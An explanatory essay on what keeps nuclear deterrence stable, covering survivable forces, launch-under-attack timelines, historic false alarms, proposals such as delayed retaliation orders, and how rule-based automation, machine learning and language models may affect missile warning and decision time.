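# What Keeps Nuclear Deterrence Stable: Decision Speed, Survivable Forces, Communications and Knowledge of the Adversary, and How AI Affects Each

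## What a nuclear deterrent has to do, and what makes it stable

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if a potential attacker expects retaliation, but a well-aimed attack may destroy much of the force needed to retaliate. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, the nuclear attack that opens a nuclear war, from a second strike, the victim's retaliation. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to destroy so much of the enemy's nuclear force that retaliation fails or is bearable. A state vulnerable to such a strike can have nuclear weapons and still lack a deterrent.

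### The weapons and who has them

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a survey for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were waiting to be dismantled.

States deliver these weapons in three ways. Land-based missiles sit in silos, which are hardened shafts at fixed sites, or on mobile launchers, which are vehicles that survive by moving and hiding. Ballistic-missile submarines survive by staying undetected at sea. Bombers and fighters carry bombs or cruise missiles. Aircraft are easy to destroy on the ground, but a commander can launch them on an uncertain warning and then recall them, whereas nobody can reliably recall a ballistic missile. The table gives Kristensen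 and Korda's estimates for each state.

| State | Usable warheads | Land-based missiles | Submarines | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324 long-range, silo and mobile | 13 | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| United States | 3,700 | 400, in silos | 14 | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
| China | 620 | about 775 launchers, not all with a nuclear role | 6 | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | none | 4 | 50 fighters |
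| United Kingdom | 225 | none | 4 | none at present |
| India | 190 | 88 launchers | 4 launched, perhaps 3 operational | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 launchers | none; a sea-launched cruise missile is in development | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | about 50 | 5 that may carry nuclear cruise missiles | about 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | several types, numbers uncertain | none thought operational | none listed |

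The United States, Russia, China and India field all three kinds, and Israel may too. Britain relies on submarines alone. It keeps one of its four at sea at a time, carrying about 40 warheads, so after a surprise attack on the ports, Britain's ability to retaliate could depend on a single crew. States also differ in readiness. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian, while Pakistan stores its warheads away from the launchers.

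### From owning weapons to striking back

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, disputed the view of most Western commentators at the time that two nuclear-armed powers would deter each other more or less automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and missiles, and the United States had ten bombs on ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that would fail only if they were inside a bomb crater, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving so large an attack.

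On this account, a second strike has to meet six requirements. The country must be able to run the force for years in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without accidents or dangerous false alarms. The force must survive the attack. Leaders must then decide to retaliate and get the order to the crews. The weapons must have the range to reach enemy territory, they must penetrate its defences, and they must destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. Shelters can make this last requirement very hard to meet. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that strong blast shelters would raise the number of weapons needed to about 60, and deep rock shelters might raise it to over a thousand.

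Systems that do well at one hurdle often do badly at another. The clearest case is the Polaris missile submarine. Wohlstetter, writing while it was still in development, rated it highly for survival but poorly for communication, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the stations that sent the orders. Small missiles are easy to hide and move, but they carry fewer decoys to confuse a defence. If a force is expensive to protect, it will be small, and a small force has more trouble getting through defences. An attacker can study all six hurdles and plan against the one where the force is weakest.

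Some of this has aged. The range problem was mostly one of short-legged bombers, and missiles that fly 10,000 kilometres or more have removed it for the major powers. The logic has lasted better than the details. Wohlstetter gave no formula, but hurdles that a weapon must clear one after another multiply, and a short product holds most of the argument:

warheads arriving = N × s × c × p

Here N is the number of warheads ready before the attack and s is the chance that a weapon survives it. The chance that an order to retaliate gets through is c, and p is the chance that the weapon then works and penetrates the defences. Take an invented state with 200 warheads. Half survive, which leaves 100. The order reaches nine in ten of those, or 90. Eight in ten of the 90 work and get through:

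200 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72

Adding warheads is a poor way to compensate for weakness in another factor. If the enemy's targeting improved until only one weapon in twenty survived, the result in the invented example would fall from 72 warheads to about 7, and the state would need an arsenal of 2,000 to get back to 72. Some factors also have more room for improvement than others. Perfect communications would raise the result only from 72 to 80, whereas perfect survival would raise it to 144.

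The product is an average, though, and can hide very different outcomes. A value of 0.9 for c might mean that nine crews in ten always receive the order, so about 72 warheads arrive every time. It might also mean that one attack in ten kills the leadership or cuts every link at once, so 80 warheads arrive nine times out of ten and none arrive the other time. A cautious attacker would hardly care about the difference, but a desperate one might, because only the second case offers a chance of escaping retaliation altogether. An average value of s can hide the same kind of risk when one discovery, such as a way to track submarines, could expose a whole fleet at once.

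The formula does not determine how many warheads must arrive to deter an attack. Wohlstetter doubted that a handful would be enough. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and thought its leaders might risk losing fewer in a bad enough crisis. That is a guess about how Soviet leaders thought, and the memory of those losses could just as well have made them more careful.

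### Why either side might strike first

Deterrence in this simple form compares striking first with peace. Glenn Kent, an American general who became an analyst at RAND, thought that this was the wrong comparison for a crisis, when a leader may doubt that peace will last the night. The leader's real alternative is then to wait and perhaps be hit. Kent's RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), puts the expected cost of waiting at the cost of going second multiplied by the probability that the enemy attacks. Call the cost of going first C₁, the cost of going second C₂ and that probability q. Striking first looks like the smaller evil when

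C₁ < q × C₂, or in other words when q > C₁ / C₂

First-strike stability is the condition in which neither side does better by striking first, even in a crisis. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) says it exists if neither superpower sees the other as having a motive to strike first. The definition refers to perceptions because q is one side's belief about what the other will decide, and the other side is forming the same kind of belief.

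The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem. Suppose that two states, A and B, both prefer peace and both have forces that a surprise attack could largely destroy.

1. A would suffer far more by going second than by going first, so A has some reason to strike if it expects an attack.
2. B can see this. B therefore raises its estimate of the chance that A will strike, even if B believes that A wants no war.
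3. B's own forces are exposed as well, so the higher estimate gives B more reason to strike.
4. A can work all this out, and raises its estimate of B in turn.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) analysed this compounding of fears as a "multiplier" effect and asked whether it could trap two players who reason well and understand their predicament. Suppose each side starts with a 10 per cent fear that the other is bent on war, and each point of fear on one side adds half a point to the chance that it strikes. The fears then run 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, and settle at 20 per cent. If each point adds 0.8 of a point instead, they settle at 50 per cent. Both cases start from the same hostility, but in the second, fear pushes each state more strongly towards using its weapons. The strength of that push depends a good deal on whether the state would lose those weapons by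 waiting.

Warning systems can also feed the loop. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) observes that a warning system may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. On a given budget, reducing one of these errors usually means accepting more of the other. A nervous state will tend to accept more false alarms to avoid missing an attack, so its rival must add the chance of a mistaken launch to its own q.

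No nuclear war has tested the argument, and it does not imply that frightened states will inevitably go to war. If two leaders each knew that the other was calm and that both forces were safe, there would be no fear to compound. Wohlstetter compared the dangerous case to a Western gun duel, in which whoever draws first may walk away unhurt and whoever waits probably dies. If both sides have forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, striking first no longer offers that advantage. Each side therefore gains from the safety of the other's weapons, a conclusion many people find odd. An enemy who does not fear losing his missiles has one less reason to fire them.

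### Putting a number on stability

Kent and his colleague David Thaler turned the comparison between going first and going second into an index, which they published in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). The cost of a nuclear war to one side is the share of its "value" that the war destroys (people, industry, leadership, conventional forces), plus a smaller term for the damage it fails to do to the enemy:

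cost = own damage + 0.3 × (1 − enemy's damage)

The 0.3 expresses a judgement that leaders care more about sparing their own country than about hurting the other. The index is then

(C₁ / C₂ for side A) × (C₁ / C₂ for side B)

It runs from 0, where one side can fight without losses by striking first, to 1, where striking first gives neither side an advantage.

In an invented example, a first strike always destroys 80 per cent of the victim's value. Retaliation destroys 40 per cent of the attacker's value if the victim's forces are vulnerable and 70 per cent if they are well protected. When both forces are vulnerable, the loss from going first is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.46, and the loss from going second is 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.98. Each side's ratio is 0.47, and the index is 0.22.

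| Whose forces are vulnerable | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Only A's | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Each ratio is also the threshold for q above which a leader has a reason to strike first. When both sides' forces are vulnerable, a leader has that reason even if he thinks an enemy attack slightly less likely than not, but when both are protected he would have to be about 85 per cent sure of one. The middle row supports Schelling's point about the enemy's safety. Only A's weapons are exposed, yet both sides have a stronger incentive to strike first than in the bottom row. B could limit the damage it suffers by striking first, and A could lose its weapons by waiting.

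In his memoir, Kent recommends using the index to compare one set of forces with another, but warns against treating it as an absolute measure of safety. The warning is fair, because two weak arsenals that could each do 10 per cent damage, whoever struck first, would get a perfect score of 1 even though they might not deter much. Kent also left stress, bad information and misread intentions out of the calculation. He treated them as part of the wider problem of crisis stability, which he did not believe anyone could quantify.

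Within those limits, Kent and colleagues found no undue instability between the American and Soviet forces of the 1980s. They also found that cutting the number of weapons does little for stability and may reduce it, because the types of weapon and how a state bases them matter more. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that a nationwide missile defence built by either superpower to compete with the other's missiles generally erodes stability. Under the formula, this may be because a defence that would be ineffective against 200 warheads might stop much of a disorganised retaliation by 90, which gives an advantage to the side that strikes first.

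Kent reports in his memoir that sending submarines to sea and dispersing missiles early in a crisis makes a first strike less attractive, although most people see such alerts as steps towards war. This is correct as measured by the index, but the index leaves out, among other things, whether the adversary would see these movements as defensive.

### Three technologies called AI

Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons tend to run together three technologies that work differently and fail differently.

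Nuclear systems have used rule-based automation for decades. Engineers write the steps in advance and the machine follows them. For example, a computer uses radar returns to calculate a missile's track and predict its point of impact. Such programs are predictable in situations their designers foresaw.

Machine learning replaces written steps with patterns that a program extracts from examples. It can sort through far more sensor data, such as satellite images, radar returns or underwater sound, than human analysts could. It can therefore affect both warning of an attack and the survivability of nuclear forces, since mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding. It is least trustworthy on cases unlike its examples, and nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on.

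Language models are trained on text and can answer questions, summarise evidence and play a role in a simulation. An agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. These systems could advise a leader on an adversary's intentions, which concerns q, or help an attacker look for flaws in the computers that carry orders, which concerns c. Their mistakes can be hard to spot because their prose is fluent.

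Nuclear states keep most of their use of AI secret. Kristensen and Korda write that AI and machine learning now contribute to many systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links that warn leaders and carry their orders. It is commonly assumed that AI mainly supports these systems by predicting maintenance, training staff and routinely monitoring the forces, rather than by targeting, advising in a crisis or holding authority to launch. That assumption is unconfirmed, and it covers only a state's own command system. An enemy's AI can change s or c even if the threatened force uses no AI.

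Survivable forces provide s, and communications provide c. A fast decision can partly substitute for s if a state launches under attack, meaning after warning but before the enemy warheads land. Knowledge of the adversary determines q. The questions are which of these parts stability depends on, how AI affects each, and how far strength in one removes the need for another. The most important question is whether a state whose forces survive and whose orders get through still needs a leader who can decide in minutes.

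## What a fast decision adds, and what it risks

A missile in a silo cannot move out of the way of an incoming warhead, but a state under attack can launch it before the warhead arrives. The state then relies on one leader making the right decision within minutes, before anyone has seen an explosion, instead of on its weapons surviving the attack or its communications working afterwards.

### Half an hour, step by step

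A long-range missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about 30 minutes. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the American procedure, which is shown in the table. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before he became a scholar and critic of nuclear command.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust and alert the warning centres |
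| 4 | Warning crews must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and crews confirm the attack |
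| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the Pentagon war room an order and proves his identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The war room encodes the order and transmits it |
| 20–22 | Crews check that the order is genuine, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | The silo missiles fire |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to think while taking in updates. About a dozen senior officials should be on the line. Blair notes that some fail to join in time, in exercises and in real events, and that those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The radars provide the first independent check on the satellites, but they report when the president is already deliberating.

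Other analysts give the president anything from two to twelve minutes to decide. Jeffrey Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, leaves two to three minutes at best. An earlier version by Lewis and Dave Schmerler left four, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Counting down to midnight with the president* (2016). The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at under ten. Andrew Brown, also writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives a figure of at most twelve, from a 2012 report by the disarmament group Global Zero.

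These estimates all start from the same half hour and differ in what they subtract. Andrew Brown allows two minutes for launching silo missiles. Blair allows ten between the president's order and the departure of the last missile, because he counts the time to encode the order, check it and fire the missiles in a staggered salvo. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. Lewis also subtracts the time officers need to judge whether the warning is a false alarm. Finding people may take up some of the minutes too, since the president's advisers may be hard to reach, as James Winnefeld (2019) points out in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, the joint American and Canadian headquarters that watches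 for attacks on North America.

A missile from a submarine near the American coast leaves no such window. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair said that its flight could take 15 minutes. By his schedule, the briefing ends after ten minutes, and the first launch from a silo comes five minutes after the president's order. Even if the president decided instantly, the first missile would launch just as the warhead arrived, and the last one five minutes later. Blair also expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected.

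American planners had worried in the 1960s that submarine missiles might stop the silos from launching, and concluded that they should fire sooner. A Strategic Air Command history of 1968, also in the Archive's collection, called firing on warning "the best military answer" to this threat. With a flight time of 15 minutes, firing on warning works only if somebody has drastically shortened the launch procedure or made the decision in advance.

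### What early launch is worth

Take the invented state with 200 warheads again. If it waits, N × s × c × p of them arrive. If it launches in time, survival and communications after the attack stop mattering, and N × p arrive. Let w be the chance that it launches in time. Readiness to launch early then adds, on average,

w × N × p × (1 − s × c)

warheads to the retaliation. The table uses p = 0.8, w = 0.7 and c = 0.9.

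| Chance that a weapon survives (s) | Warheads arriving if the state waits | Added by readiness to launch early | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 | 107 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 62 | 134 |
| 0.7 | 101 | 41 | 142 |
| 0.9 | 130 | 21 | 151 |

Early launch provides nearly the whole deterrent for a state that would lose 19 in 20 of its weapons, but it raises retaliation by about a sixth for a state that would keep nine in ten. Perfect communications would reduce the second state's gain from 21 warheads to 11.

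If anything, the formula overstates the value of early launch, because it assumes that every weapon benefits from leaving early. Submarines at sea have no need to hurry, and bombers can take off and wait, so in the American force the problem applies mostly to silo missiles. Some missiles fired early may also hit nothing useful, because many Russian silos would be empty after a first strike, as Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Prove It Before You Use It*. Early launch saves missiles but does not stop the warheads already on their way, so it saves people only if it destroys weapons that the attacker has held back.

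### The case for keeping the option

In 2018 the US Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, carried it out. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, interviewed 33 current and former officials and other experts, then tested their ideas in a workshop and two tabletop exercises. They acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective. They describe three circumstances in which the ability to act promptly could help:

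- An enemy uses nuclear weapons in a regional war, perhaps hoping that Washington will hesitate. A quick reply might discourage further strikes. The study team considers this the likeliest case, and it allows hours or days.
- An enemy is about to use nuclear weapons, and the United States could destroy some of them first. The team's main example is a war with North Korea. The time available might be minutes or hours, and the warning might be ambiguous.
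- A large attack threatens American nuclear forces or the command system. This is launch under attack, which the team calls "employ before destruction". It is the least likely case and the most dangerous, and it allows only minutes.

So the need to decide in minutes comes mainly from the rarest case. A system that took six hours to decide would be adequate for most versions of the first case.

For the third case, Chambers and colleagues offer two reasons why speed deters. First, an attacker who aims at several hundred silos cannot be sure that the missiles will still be in them. Second, he would need confidence that he could persuade American leaders to back down afterwards, and a president who has minutes to decide and hundreds of weapons ready is hard to predict. That unpredictability may deter an attack, but in Schelling's loop of mutual fear it can also raise the enemy's estimate of the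 chance that the United States will fire, by choice or by mistake.

The team considered giving up prompt launch but rejected the idea. The most drastic way to do it would be to "de-alert" the missiles, altering them so that nobody could launch them for hours or days. In a crisis, both sides would then have reason to undo the changes, and the slower side might look like a tempting target. The crisis would take on a nuclear dimension earlier. Launch crews would probably also lose proficiency and make more mistakes when they returned to alert. A bipartisan commission in 2009 and the US government's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review had also rejected de-alerting.

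The argument about a race back to alert is a good one against physical changes to the missiles, but it is much weaker against a president's decision to keep the missiles ready and not fire them on warning. Chambers and colleagues object that a public promise not to launch on warning would weaken deterrence and that a secret one might leak. How much deterrence would be lost in either case depends on how much the option of early launch was adding to it.

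If their account of American forces is right, prompt launch adds little. Submarines on patrol are highly survivable, and most of the silo missiles would remain if an enemy attacked only a few. The pressure to launch would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed. They think that Russia, the one state with enough weapons to consider such a strike, would almost certainly fail to destroy a large portion of the American force unless it became dramatically better at finding submarines. The United States is therefore near the bottom row of the table, and prompt launch is a safeguard in case its forces become less survivable.

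The same reasoning explains the proposed remedies. Better preparation of the president's advisers comes first because it costs little, followed by communications that can withstand an attack and then plans to keep the forces survivable. A president who expects the submarines to survive, and expects to be able to reach them, loses much less by letting the deadline pass and so has less need to decide quickly. Better sensors for incoming missiles would not reduce that need. They would gain only seconds or minutes, because the flight time sets the limit.

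### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated such an attack had got into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that NORAD's commander later conceded that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, missile crews went to their highest alert, and leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. Radar sites detected no missiles either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that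 some people had doubted the warning from the start because tension was low.

The alarms of June 1980 began when a 46-cent chip failed in a computer that passed warnings from NORAD to other headquarters. To test the lines, the computer constantly sent filler messages that had the same form as attack messages but normally reported zero missiles (Borning 1987). When the chip failed, twos replaced some of the zeros, and on 3 June the other headquarters received reports of 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. The satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. NORAD left the system as it was in the hope that the error would recur, and it did three days later. In 1985 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified to Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature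 reactions".

In one of these two episodes, the warning nearly reached the president. William Odom, a military assistant, telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. By the end of a second call, Brzezinski believed that 2,200 missiles were coming and that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* date it to 3 June 1980.

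Harmless missile launches can also set off warning procedures. In March 1980, missiles were launched from a site in the Kurile Islands. This was not unusual, but one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so the Pentagon and NORAD convened a threat conference. Odom (1980) reported this to Brzezinski the next day in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

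The Soviet alarm of September 1983 was harder to check because the satellite itself was wrong. It mistook sunlight and clouds over Montana and North Dakota for five missile launches. Soviet officials had 23 minutes to decide whether to retaliate, according to Connecticut Public's *In Renewed Focus On Nuclear Deterrence, Nonproliferation Expert Recalls A Close Call* (2016). Relations were very bad because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, broke protocol and reported the warning as a mistake. Reader Supported News' *What Trump Doesn't Understand About Nuclear War* gives his reasons. Petrov knew that the system was new and only partly tested, and five missiles did not fit the overwhelming American attack that Soviet doctrine predicted. His reasoning was good, but it depended on the error being small. A fault that showed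 several hundred missiles would have looked much more like the attack he had learnt to expect.

In January 1995 a false alarm reached a head of state. American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from north-western Norway to study the aurora. Andrew Brown records that it triggered the Russian warning system and that aides brought the nuclear briefcase to President Boris Yeltsin. The equipment had detected a real rocket, but people misidentified it. By most accounts the alarm ended within minutes, once the rocket's track led away from Russia.

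In 1979 and 1980 the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so officers could get an answer quickly by checking the sensors. When a satellite itself gives a false reading, the best check is a different kind of sensor. Chambers and colleagues explain that American procedure requires two independent sources using different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an attack. But in Blair's schedule the radar evidence arrives between minutes 10 and 15, so a president who had to act sooner would be relying on the satellites alone.

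### Setting the risk against the gain

The yearly risk of launching by mistake is the product of two numbers:

false alarms reaching the leader per year × chance that the leader acts on one

Chambers and colleagues consider the American risk extremely low, because officers recognised every past false alarm before the president had to make a decision. That record is reassuring but short. American warning systems gave false alarms as early as 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon. Even if false alarms reached presidents once every 20 years on average, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 60 years.

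If one such alarm occurs every 20 years on average, which is a pessimistic rate, and a president would act on one in a hundred, the risk is 1 in 2,000 each year, or about 2.5 per cent over 50 years. Both rates are guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten.

Even so, the calculation helps in judging what early launch has to achieve. If a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack would be equally bad, readiness to launch early is worth having only if it prevents more than one attack every 2,000 years. It might well do so for the state in the top row of the table. An attacker who expected 7 warheads in reply could be tempted, and an average of 114 might stop him, although he would still face only 7 three times in ten. In the bottom row, early launch raises the reply from 130 warheads to 151, and it is hard to imagine a leader who would attack if he expected 130 but not if he expected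 151.

Governments seldom publicly weigh the risk of a surprise attack against the risk of a mistaken launch. In *Prove It*, McDonnell (2018) criticized that year's US Nuclear Posture Review for asserting the threat of a surprise attack without making this comparison. He thought the risk of a surprise attack was probably insignificant and, based on the historical record, the risk of a mistaken launch was fairly large.

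The chance of acting on a false alarm also depends on the international situation, because officers judge a warning partly by it. In calm times this protects against error, as it did in 1979, but in a crisis it makes a false warning look plausible. Some procedures also loosen in a crisis. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, studied American warning rules from 2011, which allow more false reports of attacks by shorter-range missiles overseas in return for speed. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a report of such an attack, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one. The same document states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Falcone and colleagues fear that cyberattacks and machine learning in warning systems will make mistakes harder to catch.

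### Waiting, or deciding now and striking later

A state that rides out an attack lets the warheads land and retaliates with what survives. American policy already permits this. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack (Dumbacher, *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*). Some critics want to make waiting the normal plan. Andrew Brown would have the president tell the military to expect retaliation over days, which would allow time to confirm that an attack had happened, how large it was and where it came from. Blair warned in an article for the Arms Control Association that a president can become "hostage to the protocol itself". Later, in *Loose cannons* (2020), he proposed dropping launch on warning and building a command system robust enough to order a second strike after an attack.

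Waiting is risky because the first warheads might kill the president or cut the links to the forces. Winnefeld thinks it would be very difficult to get a usable order from a successor. Waiting also means losing any weapons that cannot survive the attack. The United States would lose many of its silo missiles but still have its submarines at sea. A state whose whole force is exposed would lose nearly all its ability to retaliate.

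Winnefeld proposes a way to keep the president's decision without acting on it at once, which he calls "decide under attack". It would work like this:

1. Warning arrives, and the president is unsure whether it is real.
2. The president orders a retaliation that will begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers that have already taken off and any surviving silo missiles.
3. If no warheads land, the president cancels the order. The command system is intact, because nothing has hit it.
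4. If the attack is real and kills the president, the forces carry out the order anyway. If the president survives, he can change it in the light of what has happened.

The president could still launch immediately if he were certain. Winnefeld, who had watched many exercises, thought a president would very likely be uncertain in those minutes. An uncertain president who can only launch now or do nothing may fail to answer a real attack or may answer a false one, and a delayed order reduces both dangers.

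For the invented state, on the worse reading of c = 0.9, one attack in ten prevents any retaliation. If the president gets a delayed order out beforehand seven times in ten, the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation falls from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, and no missile has to be launched on warning. A delayed order does not protect weapons from the attack, however, so it suits a state with survivable forces and little confidence in its communications.

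Critics say the president can already order a bomber strike and recall it. Winnefeld replies that bombers are a small part of the force, are rarely on alert, and might not survive or stay in contact. To the objection that his plan would make silo missiles unnecessary, he answers that the missiles still guard against a technical failure elsewhere and allow an immediate response. Dumbacher thinks the plan would cause problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies, and that the military is unlikely to adopt it.

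A less obvious risk is that communications fail after a delayed order is given. Ordinarily, the forces do not fire if the president cannot reach them, but after a delayed order they fire unless he can reach them to cancel it. Winnefeld regards the danger as minuscule, since it would take a false warning, an order to retaliate, and then the loss of either the whole command system or a president with no successor at hand. But a president may be more willing to give an order that he expects to be able to cancel. Suppose he would give a delayed order in half of all false alarms that reached him, but order an immediate launch in only one in a hundred. The delayed order would then be safer only if cancellation failed less than once in 50 times. That should be easy to achieve with undamaged links and several hours to use them. It would be much harder if an enemy could fake a warning on several systems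 at once and then disrupt communications. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and rely on the delay and on alternative ways of reaching the forces to get the cancellation through.

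## What AI does to warning and decision time

A delayed order gives a leader more time by letting him decide now and strike later. AI might help more directly, by helping him learn sooner what is happening. How much time it could save depends on what takes up the half hour.

### Which minutes AI can save

The time a president has to think is whatever the other steps leave over:

thinking time = F − W − E

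F is the missile's flight time. W is the time from the enemy launch until officers have briefed the president, and E is the time that must remain before impact for his order to take effect. In Blair's schedule, F is 30 minutes, W is 10 and E is 13, which leaves 7 minutes for the president to decide. The last column below gives rough upper limits on the time saved, calculated from the schedule rather than measured.

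| Step | Minutes after launch | What AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the exhaust | 0–1 | Almost nothing |
| Crews judge whether the warning is real | 1–4 | Up to three minutes |
| Officers reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | Little, because people have to answer the call |
| Officers brief the president | 9–10 | Seconds, though the briefing might be clearer |
| Radars confirm the attack | 10–15 | Almost nothing, because the missiles must first come into view |
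| The president deliberates | 10–17 | Nothing directly |
| Officers send the order and crews check it | 17–22 | Perhaps a minute or two, at some risk to the checks |
| Silo missiles fire | 22–27 | Nothing |

If software did the crews' three minutes of work instantly, the president would have 10 minutes to decide instead of 7. But the extra minutes would come at the start, between minutes 7 and 10, when he would have only the satellites' evidence. A minute saved in sending the order would be more useful, because he could use it after the radars had reported.

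Against a submarine missile with a flight time of 15 minutes, the same saving would give the president three minutes to get the first silo missile out, where he now has none. The last missile would still be in its silo when the warhead arrived. An enemy who moves a submarine close to the coast takes away 15 minutes, five times what the software would add.

The crews also use part of their three minutes to check whether a warning is real. In 1979 and 1980, officers exposed the false warnings by checking what the satellites and radars themselves showed. Software would have to make the same checks, because skipping them to save time would remove the step that caught the errors.

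AI could save far more time in preparing options. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that in November 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, wanted AI to help him give a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. That would matter when a president asks for an option that isn't already planned. In a large surprise attack, the president would choose among plans that officers wrote years earlier, because there wouldn't be two hours to write a new one. So the largest saving would come in something like a regional war, where Chambers and colleagues expected leaders to have hours or days anyway.

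### What the Pentagon is building

American warning systems already use AI, if the term includes rule-based programs. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, held a workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities and research institutes. Its summary, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), reports that the United States uses rule-based programs to combine early-warning data from several command centres. It adds that the military is probably exploring machine learning too.

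In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks and the false alarms they can cause, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). A track is the path a computer pieces together from successive sensor readings. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators can discard false tracks.

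A newer project is more ambitious. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies in September 2026 for software to turn scattered sensor data into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is so far a request for proposals. It sets these requirements:

- The software must combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports.
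- Results must appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two.
- Outputs must carry a confidence score and show the reasoning and the data behind them.
- Alerts must be able to go to an analyst, to a person supervising the system, or straight into automated procedures.

Five seconds is very little out of half an hour, so any large benefit to a president would have to come from better identification. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents the project mainly as help for missile defence, where operators have seconds to decide which objects to target with scarce interceptors. Missile defence can also tolerate more mistakes, because acting on a false warning wastes an interceptor, whereas firing a nuclear missile in response to one starts a war. A confidence score that is good enough for missile defence may therefore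 be far too low for a decision to launch nuclear weapons, even if the officers involved in each are looking at the same alert.

Missile defence is likely to drive much of this work. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior American officers see a key role for AI in the control system of Golden Dome, the planned national missile defence. New satellites will also produce more data to sort. According to the GAO (2026), the Pentagon has committed nearly $11 billion to a constellation of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, partly because current satellites have trouble detecting and tracking hypersonic weapons.

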